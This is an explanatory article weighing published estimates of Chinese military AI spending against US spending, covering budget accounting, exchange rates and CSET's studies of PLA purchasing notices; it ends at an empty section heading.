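# How much China's military spends on artificial intelligence compared with the US military

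## What is being compared and why it is hard to measure

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's military, including its navy and air force. Like the US military, it develops and buys artificial intelligence (AI), which is software that can do things like identify a ship in a satellite picture, translate speech or steer a drone, usually after training on large amounts of data. How the two militaries' AI spending compares depends on what one counts. No government publishes a figure for the PLA's AI spending, so every figure is an outside estimate. These range from $1.6 billion a year, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, to $70 billion a year, which a US general claimed in 2018.

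The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) puts US military spending in 2025 at $954 billion and China's at an estimated $336 billion. The American total was 2.8 times the Chinese one, down from 3.2 times in 2024. Even this ratio depends on how SIPRI counts military aid. It treats aid as spending by the donor, and the American total fell in 2025 mainly because US military aid to other countries fell.

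### China's military total

In March 2026 Beijing announced a defence budget of 1.91 trillion yuan (about $277 billion) for the year. Few outside analysts think the official budget covers all of China's military spending. *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, a survey from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares the official 2025 figure of about $246.5 billion with estimates of $335.5 billion from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and $341 billion from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS).

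The difference is off-budget spending, the military money that Beijing leaves out of its official figure. It includes some military research and development (R&D), parts of the space programme, recruitment bonuses for college students, some of the running costs of bases in the provinces, and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the same command as the PLA. The missing R&D matters most for AI, because spending on a new technology tends to go to research before it goes to purchases.

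The size of China's hidden military spending is still disputed, though the Pentagon's estimate of it has come down. In 2002 the Pentagon thought China might be spending as much as four times its announced budget. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) estimates that China probably spent $304 billion to $377 billion in 2024, which is 32 to 63 percent more than the announced $231 billion. A year earlier, the department's range was 40 to 90 percent, according to *DOD estimates actual Chinese military spending between $330B and $450B* (Bertuca, 2024).

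Some estimates in Washington are much higher. Senator Dan Sullivan said in September 2023 that China probably spent close to $700 billion, and Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimated $711 billion for 2022. National Review's *China's Hidden Military Spending* begins such an estimate by dividing the official figure of $229 billion for 2022 into equipment ($85 billion), training and maintenance ($76 billion) and personnel ($68 billion), using the proportions China last reported to the United Nations. It then adjusts each part for what the money buys in China. The result measures purchasing power rather than the amount China spent, as Business Insider pointed out about Eaglen's figure.

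*Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) is the most careful reply. It starts from the official 1.67 trillion yuan for 2024 and adds the Armed Police, the coast guard, military construction, pensions and family support, and an estimate of the R&D left out of the official figure. The total is about 2.4 trillion yuan, or $333 billion at the market exchange rate. The paper's own adjustment for purchasing power raises this to $471 billion ($474 billion with newer price data). Others had broadened only the Chinese figure, but this paper also adds veterans' benefits and the coast guard to the Pentagon's budget, and in the upper version the rest of the Department of Homeland Security. The American total is then $1,229 billion to $1,319 billion, so China spends 36 to 38 percent as much after adjusting for purchasing power.

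*Estimating Foreign Military Investment* (Yerger, Hodgins and Ma, 2024), a study from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, estimates that China's military spending in 2020 was about $500 billion, or 66 percent of the US military budget. This is higher than the $471 billion estimate, which is for 2024. Most of the gap between the study's estimate and China's official budget comes from how it converts currency.

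In late 2026, President Trump gave a far higher figure than any of these analysts, writing that China was spending "over 4 Trillion Dollars, including Subsidies" on its military. ChinaTechNews' *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026) quotes the post but gives no source for the number. SIPRI's total for all the world's militaries in 2025 is $2.887 trillion.

### Turning yuan into dollars

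There are two usual ways to convert Chinese spending to dollars. The market exchange rate is the price at which traders swap the currencies. Purchasing power parity (PPP) is a rate based on what money buys in each country. If a basket of goods costs 420 yuan in China and $100 in the United States, the PPP rate is 4.2 yuan to the dollar. Fravel and colleagues list three rates for 2017, with the PPP rates drawn from World Bank price surveys. A PLA contract worth 1 billion yuan would have a different dollar value under each.

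| Rate | Yuan per dollar | 1 billion yuan in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rate | 6.8 | $147 million |
| PPP, whole economy | 4.2 | $238 million |
| PPP, machinery and equipment | 9.3 | $108 million |

The last row shows that, contrary to common belief, not everything is cheaper in China. Food, clothing and labour are, but advanced machinery often is not. Chinese buyers face tariffs and sanctions on foreign parts, while failed programmes and short production runs add to the cost of domestic substitutes. Fravel and colleagues name AI among the sectors where developing a domestic equivalent may cost more than buying the foreign product.

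Neither market exchange rates nor PPP rates fit military goods well. A market rate suits internationally traded goods, such as high-end chips and aircraft engines, but undervalues a conscript's pay or a barracks. PPP rates compare the prices of equivalent goods in each country, which are easy to find for a T-shirt but very hard to find for a submarine. Beijing also publishes no detailed prices for military goods, so analysts cannot price a basket of them even if they agree on what belongs in it.

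Another drawback of the market rate is that it fluctuates. China's official budget rose by 7 percent in yuan between 2025 and 2026, but CSIS's dollar figures for the two years differ by about 12 percent.

Yerger and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. They argue that the market exchange rate understates the value of Chinese weapons, because state-owned firms build most of them at home and they are never priced on the world market. They convert equipment spending at 4.78 yuan to the dollar, while Fravel and colleagues use 9.3, so the same purchase is nearly twice as large in dollars under Yerger's rate. Yerger and colleagues' rate for the whole budget is 3.67, which converts their total of 1.83 trillion yuan to about $498 billion. At the market rate of 6.9, the total would be $265 billion.

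The choice of conversion rate affects AI most directly through R&D. Fravel and colleagues find roughly 250 billion yuan of R&D outside the official budget, and Yerger and colleagues find roughly 262 billion. Fravel and colleagues convert their figure at the market rate, which gives $34.8 billion. Yerger and colleagues treat R&D as something that countries do not trade, so they use the whole-economy PPP rate of about 4.2 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, the 250 billion yuan would be about $60 billion. The PPP rate suits domestic costs such as programmers' salaries, while the market rate suits imports such as AI chips, and nobody outside China knows how the PLA's AI money divides between the two. Both teams' conversions also rely on proxies. Fravel and colleagues use a price survey of machinery in general, and Yerger and colleagues use the US procurement budget to guess how much Chinese equipment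 is tradable.

One way to compare spending without an exchange rate is to price the hardware itself. The Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy in Washington, did this in a study that CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* made public on 4 December 2026. The firm's founder, Jackie Deal, told CBS that the study estimated what it would cost the United States to procure comparable systems. The study estimates that the PLA spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. According to The Jerusalem Post's *China overtakes US in spending on defense procurement*, the consultancy dates the Chinese lead to 2022, when it was about $3 billion, and finds that the Pentagon spends the largest share of its money on operations and upkeep.

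That method estimates what an American buyer would have to pay for China's new arsenal, not what China paid. If American shipyards become more expensive, China's estimated spending rises even if nothing changes in China. The estimate also depends on the Chinese ship being comparable to the American one. Noude (2026), in *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements*, notes that other researchers dispute purchasing-power comparisons of this kind and consider the Chinese estimates inflated. China's own reporting allows a rough check. Beijing told the United Nations that equipment took 42.4 percent of its military spending in 2024. Applied to the official budget of $231 billion, that share is about $98 billion. Off-budget purchases and American prices presumably account for the remaining $60 billion of the $158 billion estimate, in unknown proportions. The $158 billion covers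 equipment of every kind, from warships to satellites, so an AI figure cannot be derived from it.

### What counts as military AI spending

Conversion into dollars can double or halve a Chinese figure, but only a change in what counts as "AI spending" can turn $1.6 billion into $70 billion. That definition can vary in several ways.

R&D is money for inventing and testing systems, and procurement is money for buying equipment, software and services. American budgets list them separately. China announces neither figure, and its reports to the United Nations put both under "equipment". Chinese science budgets therefore show mainly R&D, and purchasing notices show mainly procurement, so neither source gives the total. Comparisons are distorted even more when they count different categories for each country. Fravel and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Frederico Bartels of the Heritage Foundation,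 a conservative think tank. The study took R&D out of the American budget and compared the remainder with a Chinese total to which off-budget R&D had been added.

A second distinction is between AI and autonomy, which is the ability of a vehicle or weapon to act without step-by-step human control. The two can overlap, but a cruise missile that follows a stored route has some autonomy and may contain no AI, while a program that sorts satellite images uses AI but doesn't control a vehicle or weapon. Some budget counts include both, and others include only AI. Marketing also makes them harder to tell apart. The US Department of Defense describes Chinese unmanned systems whose makers advertised AI for navigation and for coordination with other machines, but which generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance or pilot them remotely.

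Even with a firm definition of AI, estimates of spending depend on how much of a machine is counted. For example, if a military ordered 100 drones at $1 million each, and $50,000 of each drone's price paid for target-recognition software, its AI spending would be $100 million counting the whole drones or $5 million counting only the software. This twentyfold difference is larger than any in the debate over exchange rates, and the problem arises for both countries.

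Estimates also depend on whose money is included. ChinaTechNews reports a Stanford University estimate that Chinese government funds invested roughly $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages nearly $8 billion a year, almost five times CSET's figure for the PLA. Some of what those companies make will be useful to the PLA, but the money is not military spending in the ordinary sense, and a comparison that includes it should also include its American counterpart. Dividing civilian from military research is also guesswork. Yerger and colleagues assumed that half the research budget at universities with the closest defence ties went to defence, and a tenth at those with the loosest. The resulting 105 billion yuan makes up two-fifths of all the off-budget R&D they found, and they call the evidence behind the proportions anecdotal.

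Finally, comparing a US budget request with an estimate of what the PLA has already bought mixes planned and actual spending. A request is what the administration asks of Congress, which may grant less or more. Congress had not passed the $1.54 trillion requested for defence in 2027 when CSIS described it. The Pentagon can also take years to pay out the money Congress does grant. Of the $127 billion in extra funds it received for Ukraine-related support between 2022 and 2025, it had paid out only $65.1 billion by the end of 2025, according to SIPRI.

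## The $70 billion claim and the 2019 estimate from science budgets

The $70 billion figure for China comes from a July 2018 speech by Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, then the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Jamieson said at an Air Force Association breakfast that total spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017. She expected it to reach at least $70 billion by 2020, which would require growth of about 80 percent a year. The method behind the two numbers is not public.

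Jamieson did not say that the money was military, or that it came from the government or went to research. *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence* (Pawlyk, 2018), a report of the speech, suggests a very broad scope, since one of Jamieson's examples was a group of "artificial intelligence cities" where facial recognition software tracks residents. But Jamieson also told the audience to compare Chinese spending with "what we're spending", and the comparisons that followed were mostly with the Pentagon. The American figure was also unclear, because Pawlyk's article put the Pentagon's AI effort at "hundreds of millions" of dollars but also cited a count by the research firm Govini that implies about $2.4 billion for 2017.

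A year later, in The Hill's *America is in an AI fight for its life*, Dan Wood, a US Army officer, and Bradley Bowman of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, compared China's $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to invest in AI R&D in fiscal 2020. They called the difference an American "investment shortfall". The ratio is more than 17 to 1, but it compares a forecast for the whole of China, including companies, with one US department's research plan.

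### The estimate from science budgets

*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), a CSET paper, instead bases its estimate on Chinese government accounts. The estimate covers only R&D in 2018 and leaves out purchases of finished systems. China's finance ministry reported that central and local governments spent 832.7 billion yuan on science and technology that year. The ministry listed purposes for 523.9 billion yuan, and the military estimate starts from the other 308.8 billion, for which it listed none.

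| Step | Assumption | Billion yuan | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science spending with no stated purpose | All of it is military | 308.8 | 44.8 |
| Military R&D | 60 percent of the line above | 185 | 27 |
| Military AI R&D, high | 10 percent of military R&D | 18.5 | 2.7 |
| Military AI R&D, low | 1 percent of military R&D | 1.85 | 0.3 |

Acharya and Arnold gave the result "very low certainty". They thought it highly unlikely that all of the unexplained money was military, and used the full amount only to get an upper limit.

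The first two assumptions come from a 2014 article in *Science* by Yutao Sun and Cong Cao, who study Chinese science policy. According to Chemistry World, they analysed the accounts of 71 central government agencies for 2011, the first year for which such data existed. They attributed 105.9 billion yuan of undisclosed science and technology money to China's defence agencies and estimated that 57.5 percent of it was R&D, which Acharya and Arnold rounded to 60. They had to estimate the share because Beijing includes R&D in a wider science and technology total, a practice Sun and Cao criticise in the University of Nottingham's *China's reform of R&D budget management doesn't go far enough* (2014).

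Sun and Cao studied only the central government, but most of the unexplained money in 2018 was local. Acharya and Arnold included the local money partly because the central remainder had shrunk to 88 billion yuan, and they doubted that military research had shrunk with it. They put the local remainder at 300 billion yuan, which cannot be right if the total is 308.8 billion. If only the central 88 billion was military, the same percentages give $77 million to $765 million. The low estimate could therefore be lower than the $0.3 billion in the table, which combines the lowest AI share with the largest possible military total.

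The estimate may also leave out some spending, because Beijing says its official defence budget pays for some R&D. Any AI research funded that way would come on top of the $2.7 billion, which later CSET work used as a ceiling.

Other evidence on the 185 billion yuan estimate for 2018 is mixed. To reach it from Sun and Cao's figure for 2011, military R&D would have had to grow by 17 percent a year. If it had grown by 12.7 percent a year, as China's public R&D did as a whole, the 2018 figure would be about 140 billion yuan, and the upper estimate for AI would fall to $2 billion. Dennis Blasko, an analyst of the Chinese military, put military R&D at only $9.4 billion to $11.7 billion in 2013, by applying the political scientist Tai Ming Cheung's estimate that 8 to 10 percent of defence spending goes to R&D. That is less than half of the $27 billion that Acharya and Arnold used for 2018. But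 two more years of 17 percent growth would take 185 billion yuan to about 253 billion in 2020, close to the 262 billion of off-budget R&D that Yerger and colleagues later estimated for that year.

The AI share is the weakest step, since it alone accounts for the tenfold range and none of the evidence for it is military. Acharya and Arnold took it from two civilian programmes:

- The National Natural Science Foundation of China is the country's largest funder of basic research. Its own figures for its main grant programme put AI at 1.2 percent of the money in 2018, or 3.2 percent with automation. A keyword search of its grants gave 3.1 percent.
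- The National Key R&D Programs fund applied research. Acharya and Arnold checked 594 sub-projects in funding calls from October 2018 to August 2019. Only 22 mentioned AI, intelligent systems or an AI method, while 85 passed a looser test that also accepted "smart" technology, robotics and autonomy. They assumed that the sub-projects within each programme received equal funding, which gave 3 percent of the money on the strict test and 13 percent on the loose one. They then cut the 13 to 10, because much of that money probably went to hardware.

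Acharya and Arnold applied these shares to the military because they had no evidence that it devoted much more or less of its research money to AI. The military was certainly interested in AI. *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes two military research centres, one for AI and one for unmanned systems, that China founded in early 2018. Each soon had more than 100 researchers. If each researcher cost as much as an employee of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, 200 of them would cost about $115 million a year, but Chinese salaries were generally much lower. These were only two centres, and their staff numbers are little guide to the PLA's other laboratories or the state-owned arms makers.

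The conversion to dollars adds further doubt. Acharya and Arnold used the market rate of 6.9 yuan to the dollar. At the whole-economy purchasing power rate of about 4.2, the upper figure would be $4.4 billion.

Even so, the calculation rules out $70 billion as a figure for Chinese military research. If all 185 billion yuan had gone to AI, the total would have been $27 billion. Government AI research of all kinds could not have reached $70 billion either, since the finance ministry itemised only $63.3 billion of R&D across every field of science. Acharya and Arnold did not test Jamieson's actual claim, which was about all spending on AI systems by anyone in China.

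For civilian government research, they applied the same programmes' AI shares to itemised R&D spending and estimated $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion. Adding the military estimate brought the 2018 total to between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion. They asked readers to treat all these figures as rough orders of magnitude.

### A lower count of civilian research

Two months later the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, published *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*. Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) found $138 million of Chinese government spending on civilian AI research in 2018 that was at least partly comparable with US federal spending. They called this a lower bound. It is less than a tenth of the $1.7 billion at the bottom of CSET's civilian range.

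Most of the gap comes from extrapolation. Colvin and colleagues counted only the money they could trace in three programmes. Acharya and Arnold calculated AI's share of two programmes, which made up about a tenth of the civilian research budget, and applied those shares to the whole budget. Colvin and colleagues object to this extrapolation because both teams had picked programmes already known to fund AI, so a smaller share of the rest of the budget may go to AI.

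The remaining difference is one of definition, and it shows when both teams look at the same programmes.

| Programme, 2018 | Colvin and colleagues | Acharya and Arnold |
|---|---|---|
| National Natural Science Foundation | $32 million (1.0% of money examined) | $18–54 million (1.1–3.2%) |
| National Key R&D Programs | $24 million (0.7%) | $62–267 million (3–13%) |
| New Generation AI Megaproject | $82 million | $131 million |

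Colvin and colleagues used the same category the US government uses to count its own civilian AI research. It includes a project only if AI is the main subject, so a robot with machine vision counts as robotics. Their keyword search of the National Key R&D Programs found 61 projects, but they kept 11 after reading the descriptions. Many of the others used terms like "artificial intelligence" but had little or nothing to do with AI.

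Applying Colvin and colleagues' stricter shares of 0.7 to 1.0 percent to CSET's 185 billion yuan of military R&D gives $190 million to $270 million for military AI research, at or below the bottom of CSET's range. This probably leaves out some AI work. The 2020 US budget had $654 million in the same category and another $319 million of AI research in others, such as robotics. If Chinese research were split the same way, the strict count would leave out about a third of it. Colvin and colleagues concluded that nobody could credibly estimate even China's civilian total from public data.

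### Guidance funds

Neither team counted guidance funds, which are state-backed investment funds, as research. A central or local government puts in some money, raises more from private investors and state-owned companies, and buys shares in businesses, which can spend the money on research, marketing or anything else. By the end of 2018, China had announced more than a thousand such funds, with targets totaling over $1.7 trillion.

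These targets help explain why so many people believed that China was spending tens of billions. CNAS wrote in February 2019 that Chinese government spending on AI was "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars", and cited at least two regional governments that had each committed 100 billion yuan (about $14.7 billion). Tianjin and Shanghai had both announced AI funds of that size in 2018. But Shanghai's fund started in August 2019 with a tenth of its target, according to Acharya and Arnold, and Tianjin's fund set aside 30 percent for smart manufacturing.

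A target is the amount a government hopes to raise, mostly from others. Some targets were implausible from the start. A fund in Hubei province aimed to attract 1 trillion yuan, about a third of the province's yearly economic output. Funds also take as long as ten years to invest what they raise, so comparing a target with one year of American spending exaggerates Chinese spending in two ways.

Acharya and Arnold tried to estimate how much the funds invested in AI in 2018. They identified 48 funds that focused on AI or on strategic or emerging technology, with combined targets of $628 billion. Guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of their targets, so these 48 had at most about $209 billion. A large national fund for computer chips had been investing 20 percent of its capital a year, which is unusually fast for such funds. At that rate, the 48 funds would have invested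 about $40 billion in 2018. Most of them covered many technologies, so Acharya and Arnold assumed that 5 to 20 percent went to AI, roughly twice the share in research grants. That gives $2 billion to $8 billion, or at most about 1 percent of the announced targets.

Even the $8 billion is probably too high. Colvin and colleagues point out that AI companies received about $6 billion from all investors in 2018, so guidance funds cannot have put in more than that. Stanford's estimate of nearly $8 billion a year from Chinese government funds presumably counts many more firms as AI companies.

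### Whether civilian AI should count as military

The CSET paper changed the argument in Washington, at least in the press. The South China Morning Post pointed out in *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* that a lower estimate would weaken the case for raising American AI spending to keep up with China. A month earlier, a US government commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said that China was investing more in AI than the United States.

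MIT Technology Review went further and suggested that the United States "could possibly outspend" China on military AI, because most of the planned US AI budget for 2020 went to defence. The magazine later amended the article to be more cautious about the Chinese military figure. The American figure of $4 billion also called for caution, because it was a plan for fiscal 2020. The same count gave only about $1.4 billion for 2019, well within CSET's range of $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion for China in 2018.

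The Next Web's *Why China's 'military AI budget' is irrelevant* (2019) rejected the whole comparison, arguing that "all AI is military AI". It said that software the Chinese online retailer Alibaba uses to judge outfits could be adapted to guide missiles, and that it therefore does not matter which budget paid for it.

This has some merit, especially in China. Bartels (2022), in *Persistent Knowledge Gaps in the Chinese Defense Budget*, writes that the policy of civil-military fusion lets the PLA easily use technology from civilian institutions. A report from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC 2025) describes a newer and broader policy, "national strategic integration", that ties the civilian and military science systems closer together. In the United States, a company can refuse to work for the military, as Wood and Bowman complained in The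 Hill.

A comparison that includes civilian research for China should include it for the United States too. Counting all government AI research, China spent an estimated $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion in 2018. The United States planned to spend about $5 billion in 2020, with $4 billion from the Pentagon and nearly $1 billion from civilian agencies. That is close to the middle of the Chinese range, so the broader count does not put either country ahead. In the CSET paper, Acharya and Arnold found only that the two countries' spending was of the same order of magnitude, though The Next Web took the paper to show that China was probably outspending the United States on AI research overall.

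Because Alibaba's software is commercial, the comparison would have to include private investment in both countries as well as government research. The United States was probably well ahead in private investment. Chinese companies received about 29 percent of the roughly $20 billion invested in AI start-ups worldwide in 2018. Acharya and Arnold did not calculate the American share, but they expected a comparison that included such investment to favour the United States.

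Civilian AI research may help the PLA more than it helps the Pentagon for the same spending, because Beijing can compel cooperation, but nobody has measured how much more. Turning shopping software into a targeting system also takes military data, testing and engineering, which a military AI budget pays for. Much civilian AI research crosses borders, so either military can use work that the other country's companies and universities paid for. CNAS cites a study from Tsinghua University in Beijing which found that more than half of China's AI papers had foreign co-authors, and adds that even purely Chinese successes often build on open-source software from international groups.

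## The 2021 estimate from PLA purchasing notices

CSET's second estimate is based on the notices that Chinese military units and state-owned arms makers publish when they want to buy something, and again when a supplier wins the contract. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) uses these notices to estimate that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment.

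They collected notices from April to November 2020 and narrowed them down in steps.

| Step | Notices |
|---|---|
| All purchasing notices | 66,207 |
| Awards of equipment contracts | 21,086 |
| Public awards (neither confidential nor secret) | 18,354 |
| Awards containing one of 14 keywords | 523 |
| Awards related to AI or autonomy, after a check by hand | 343 |

"Equipment" included software and components, and the public awards ranged from toilet seats to combat drones. The keywords were broad and included "algorithm", "unmanned", "robot" and "intelligent". A search for "learning" found contracts for both machine learning and military education, so Fedasiuk and colleagues read through the 523 hits and removed 180.

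The remaining 343 contracts are 1.9 percent of the 18,354 public awards. Fedasiuk and colleagues applied this share to an estimate of all PLA equipment spending. Equipment accounted for 41 percent of the official defence budget in 2017, the latest year for which they had a breakdown. For 2021, 41 percent of the $209 billion budget is about $86 billion, and 1.9 percent of that is $1.6 billion.

### What the PLA bought

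Of the 343 contracts, 121 were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly drones. Another 63 were for intelligence and surveillance, such as software that analyses satellite images, and 38 were for maintenance and logistics. Information and electronic warfare accounted for 29. Where a notice gave a price, the average was about $240,000. The largest contract was $3 million for a platform to manage drone data, and the smallest was $1,300 for an "intelligent" alarm.

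The count used a loose definition of AI. It included off-the-shelf drones, automatic weather monitoring and "intelligent" power distribution, but not "intelligent" welding systems. Nearly all the vehicle contracts contained the word "intelligent", but Fedasiuk and colleagues could not tell what that meant in practice or whether the vehicles used machine learning. Without these contracts, which make up more than a third of the $1.6 billion estimate, the AI share falls to 1.2 percent and the estimate to about $1.0 billion. Excluding all of them is probably too strict, since some of the drones must have used AI.

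### From notices to money

The last step is the weakest because it assumes that AI's share of the money is the same as its share of the notices. The 1.9 percent is a share of notices, and a notice for ball bearings counts as much as one for a combat drone.

The prices in the notices add up to far less than $1.6 billion. Only 205 of the 343 contracts had a published price, and those contracts totaled about $49 million. (An endnote in the report gives this total as 3.5 billion yuan, which must be a slip for about 350 million, since the average contract was 1.7 million yuan.) If the other 138 contracts cost as much on average, all 343 were worth about $82 million. At that rate, a full year of contracts would be worth roughly $120 million, or one-thirteenth of the estimate.

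The rest would have to come from purchases that outsiders cannot see. If public awards of all kinds averaged $240,000, as the AI awards did, they would total $6.6 billion a year, or 8 percent of the $86 billion equipment budget. The other 92 percent presumably includes most of China's warships, fighter jets and missiles. The PLA Air Force published only 199 public equipment awards in the eight months, and the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, published 69. Fedasiuk and colleagues think the PLA's largest programmes are secret or missing from their data for some other reason.

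They nevertheless call $1.6 billion a "floor" and give reasons to think the true figure is higher. AI is a new technology, so more of the money probably goes to research than to finished products. The most expensive AI projects are probably secret, and off-budget purchases probably bring equipment spending above $86 billion.

These reasons are plausible, but they do not make $1.6 billion a minimum. The first is about research, which the estimate was not meant to cover. The second, secrecy, also applies to expensive projects such as a nuclear submarine programme, where AI may be a tiny part of the cost. If AI gets less than 1.9 percent of the spending that outsiders cannot see, the PLA could be spending less than $1.6 billion on AI equipment. The only minimum the notices support is the $49 million in published prices, and even that depends on the loose definition of AI.

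Secret notices are a smaller problem than purchases with no notice at all. About one in eight of the equipment awards CSET collected were confidential or secret, and the 1.9 percent figure excludes them. If AI were twice as common among them as among the public awards, the overall share would rise only to 2.1 percent.

### Who was buying

The AI share also depends on the buyer. The PLA's five service branches at the time were the Ground Force, Navy, Air Force, Rocket Force and Strategic Support Force (which handled space, cyber and information warfare). These branches awarded only 3,726 of the 18,354 public contracts. State-owned arms makers awarded most of the others, and the rest came from regional commands, military research institutes and military universities.

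AI made up 5.0 percent of the service branches' contracts (188 AI contracts) and 1.1 percent of other buyers' contracts (155). Applying these shares to the same $86 billion gives $4.3 billion and $0.9 billion, respectively.

The higher figure of five percent probably overstates the share of spending, because the service branches' public notices seem to leave out most of the large weapons they order, which take up much of the equipment budget. The argument for using it is that the branches buy equipment for military operations, while an arms maker that orders ball bearings is buying parts for a weapon that the PLA will pay for later.

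The mismatch in dates matters less. Fedasiuk and colleagues combined 2020 notices with a 2021 budget and a 2017 equipment share. With the 2017 equipment budget of $64 billion, the estimate would be $1.2 billion, so an estimate using only 2020 data would probably fall between $1.2 billion and $1.6 billion.

### The same calculation with newer budgets

China's military budget has grown since 2021. If equipment still takes 41 percent, the official 2026 budget of $277 billion includes about $114 billion for equipment, and 1.9 percent of that is $2.2 billion. The Long Term Strategy Group used American prices to estimate that China spent $158 billion on equipment in 2024, and 1.9 percent of that is $3.0 billion.

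| Version of the calculation | AI share of notices | Equipment spending | AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk and colleagues | 1.9% | $86 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Without vehicle contracts | 1.2% | $86 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Service branches only | 5.0% | $86 billion | $4.3 billion |
| All other buyers | 1.1% | $86 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Official 2026 budget | 1.9% | $114 billion | $2.2 billion |
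| Long Term Strategy Group, 2024 | 1.9% | $158 billion | $3.0 billion |

The last two rows are illustrations that hold the AI share at its 2020 level, although AI has changed a lot since then and the PLA has made it a priority. If the share has doubled, both results double. Combining the service branches' 5.0 percent with the $158 billion would give $8 billion without any new evidence about AI.

### Notices from 2023 and 2024

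A newer AI share would improve the estimate, and CSET has kept collecting notices. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 that list a price total $535.5 million. If the unpriced contracts cost the same on average, the whole set was worth about $730 million, or roughly $370 million a year. The true figure for public contracts is somewhat higher, because CSET is missing a batch of notices from the first four months of 2023.

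That is about three times the $120 million a year for 2020, but some of the increase comes from counting more kinds of purchase. The 2021 study searched for 14 keywords, while McFaul and colleagues used hundreds, including "data", "server" and "simulation". They also used an AI model to classify each notice, and a person decided the cases where the model and the keywords gave different results. Their definition includes data collection and hardware that "may" enable AI.

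Comparing the same months within the newer data avoids this problem. CSET found 1,039 AI-related awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 from May to December 2024, a rise of 20 percent, though CSET reports it as 16 percent. The value of the awards rose by 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. The PLA's public purchases of AI were growing, but two years of data are not enough to establish a trend.

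McFaul and colleagues studied who sells AI to the PLA. They found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract, and looked closely at the 338 that had won two or more. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. McFaul and colleagues did not estimate the PLA's total AI spending or report how many award notices of all kinds the PLA published in those years, so their count of AI award notices cannot replace the 1.9 percent.

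Their results also show how misleading a count of notices can be. Companies without reported state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned firms or research institutions. But they received only $100.8 million, about a quarter of the money, while state-owned firms received $242.9 million and research institutions $43.4 million. The average state-owned firm's contract was worth about $747,000, more than four times the average for the other companies. If AI contracts and other military contracts differ nearly as much in average value, the $1.6 billion estimate could be several times too high or too low.

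CSET's next study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), looked at an earlier stage of buying. It examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, in which the PLA describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. It focused on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. The PLA asked for software to help commanders make decisions, tools to find submarines in sonar data, and systems to make and detect deepfakes. One request for a security system included more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and more than 130 pairs of translation glasses.

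Most of the requests had fairly small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was trying out many systems and did not expect all of them to work. They found no requests for major weapons systems, and their data excludes classified documents. They did not add up the budgets or estimate total spending. Such a total would be hard to interpret because a request does not show that the PLA bought anything.

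The newer evidence is also harder to check. CSET published the raw award data behind the 2021 report on GitHub, so anyone who disagrees with its definition of AI can recount the contracts. The requests in the 2026 study are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues withheld references to individual documents because they are sensitive. CSET's *Letter from the Director* (2026) describes both papers as the start of a series based on the PLA's purchasing records.

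### From a "floor" to an "edge"

Fedasiuk and colleagues set their $1.6 billion "floor" beside a "ceiling" of $2.7 billion, the upper end of CSET's 2019 estimate from science budgets. They concluded that Chinese military spending on AI was in the low billions of dollars a year. The floor covers equipment and the ceiling covers R&D in 2018, so they are not two ends of a range for the same spending.

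The two estimates should be added together because a military pays for both R&D and equipment. Adding the low R&D estimate of $0.3 billion to the $1.6 billion for equipment gives at least $1.9 billion, if one accepts both estimates. The total has no upper limit because the equipment estimate has none. It may also count some money twice, because some of the 343 "equipment" contracts were for research, including one on how to test a drone that jams microwave signals. "Low billions" is still a reasonable guess, but it could be too high or too low.

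Fedasiuk and colleagues used this assumed range to compare the two militaries. In the body of the report, they listed differences in definitions, accounting, openness and currency, then wrote that *if* the PLA spent between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion, its AI spending was "likely on par with that of the U.S. military". In the executive summary, they dropped the condition and called PLA investment "roughly equivalent" to that of the US military.

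The South China Morning Post went further in *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research*, reporting that PLA spending might be higher than America's. The headline was about research, but the report's new estimate was for equipment. The article also reversed the report's finding that only 22 of the PLA's 273 known AI suppliers faced US trade restrictions, stating instead that only 22 were free of them. CSET then linked to the article on its own website with a note that the Chinese military "could be investing more" in AI than the United States.

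China's "edge" depends on which American spending one counts. The article put the Pentagon's spending at $800 million to $1.3 billion for AI and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. China is clearly ahead only if one leaves out the unmanned and autonomous systems, yet drones and other vehicles made up more than a third of the Chinese contracts.

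## What the US military spends, and whether the two are level

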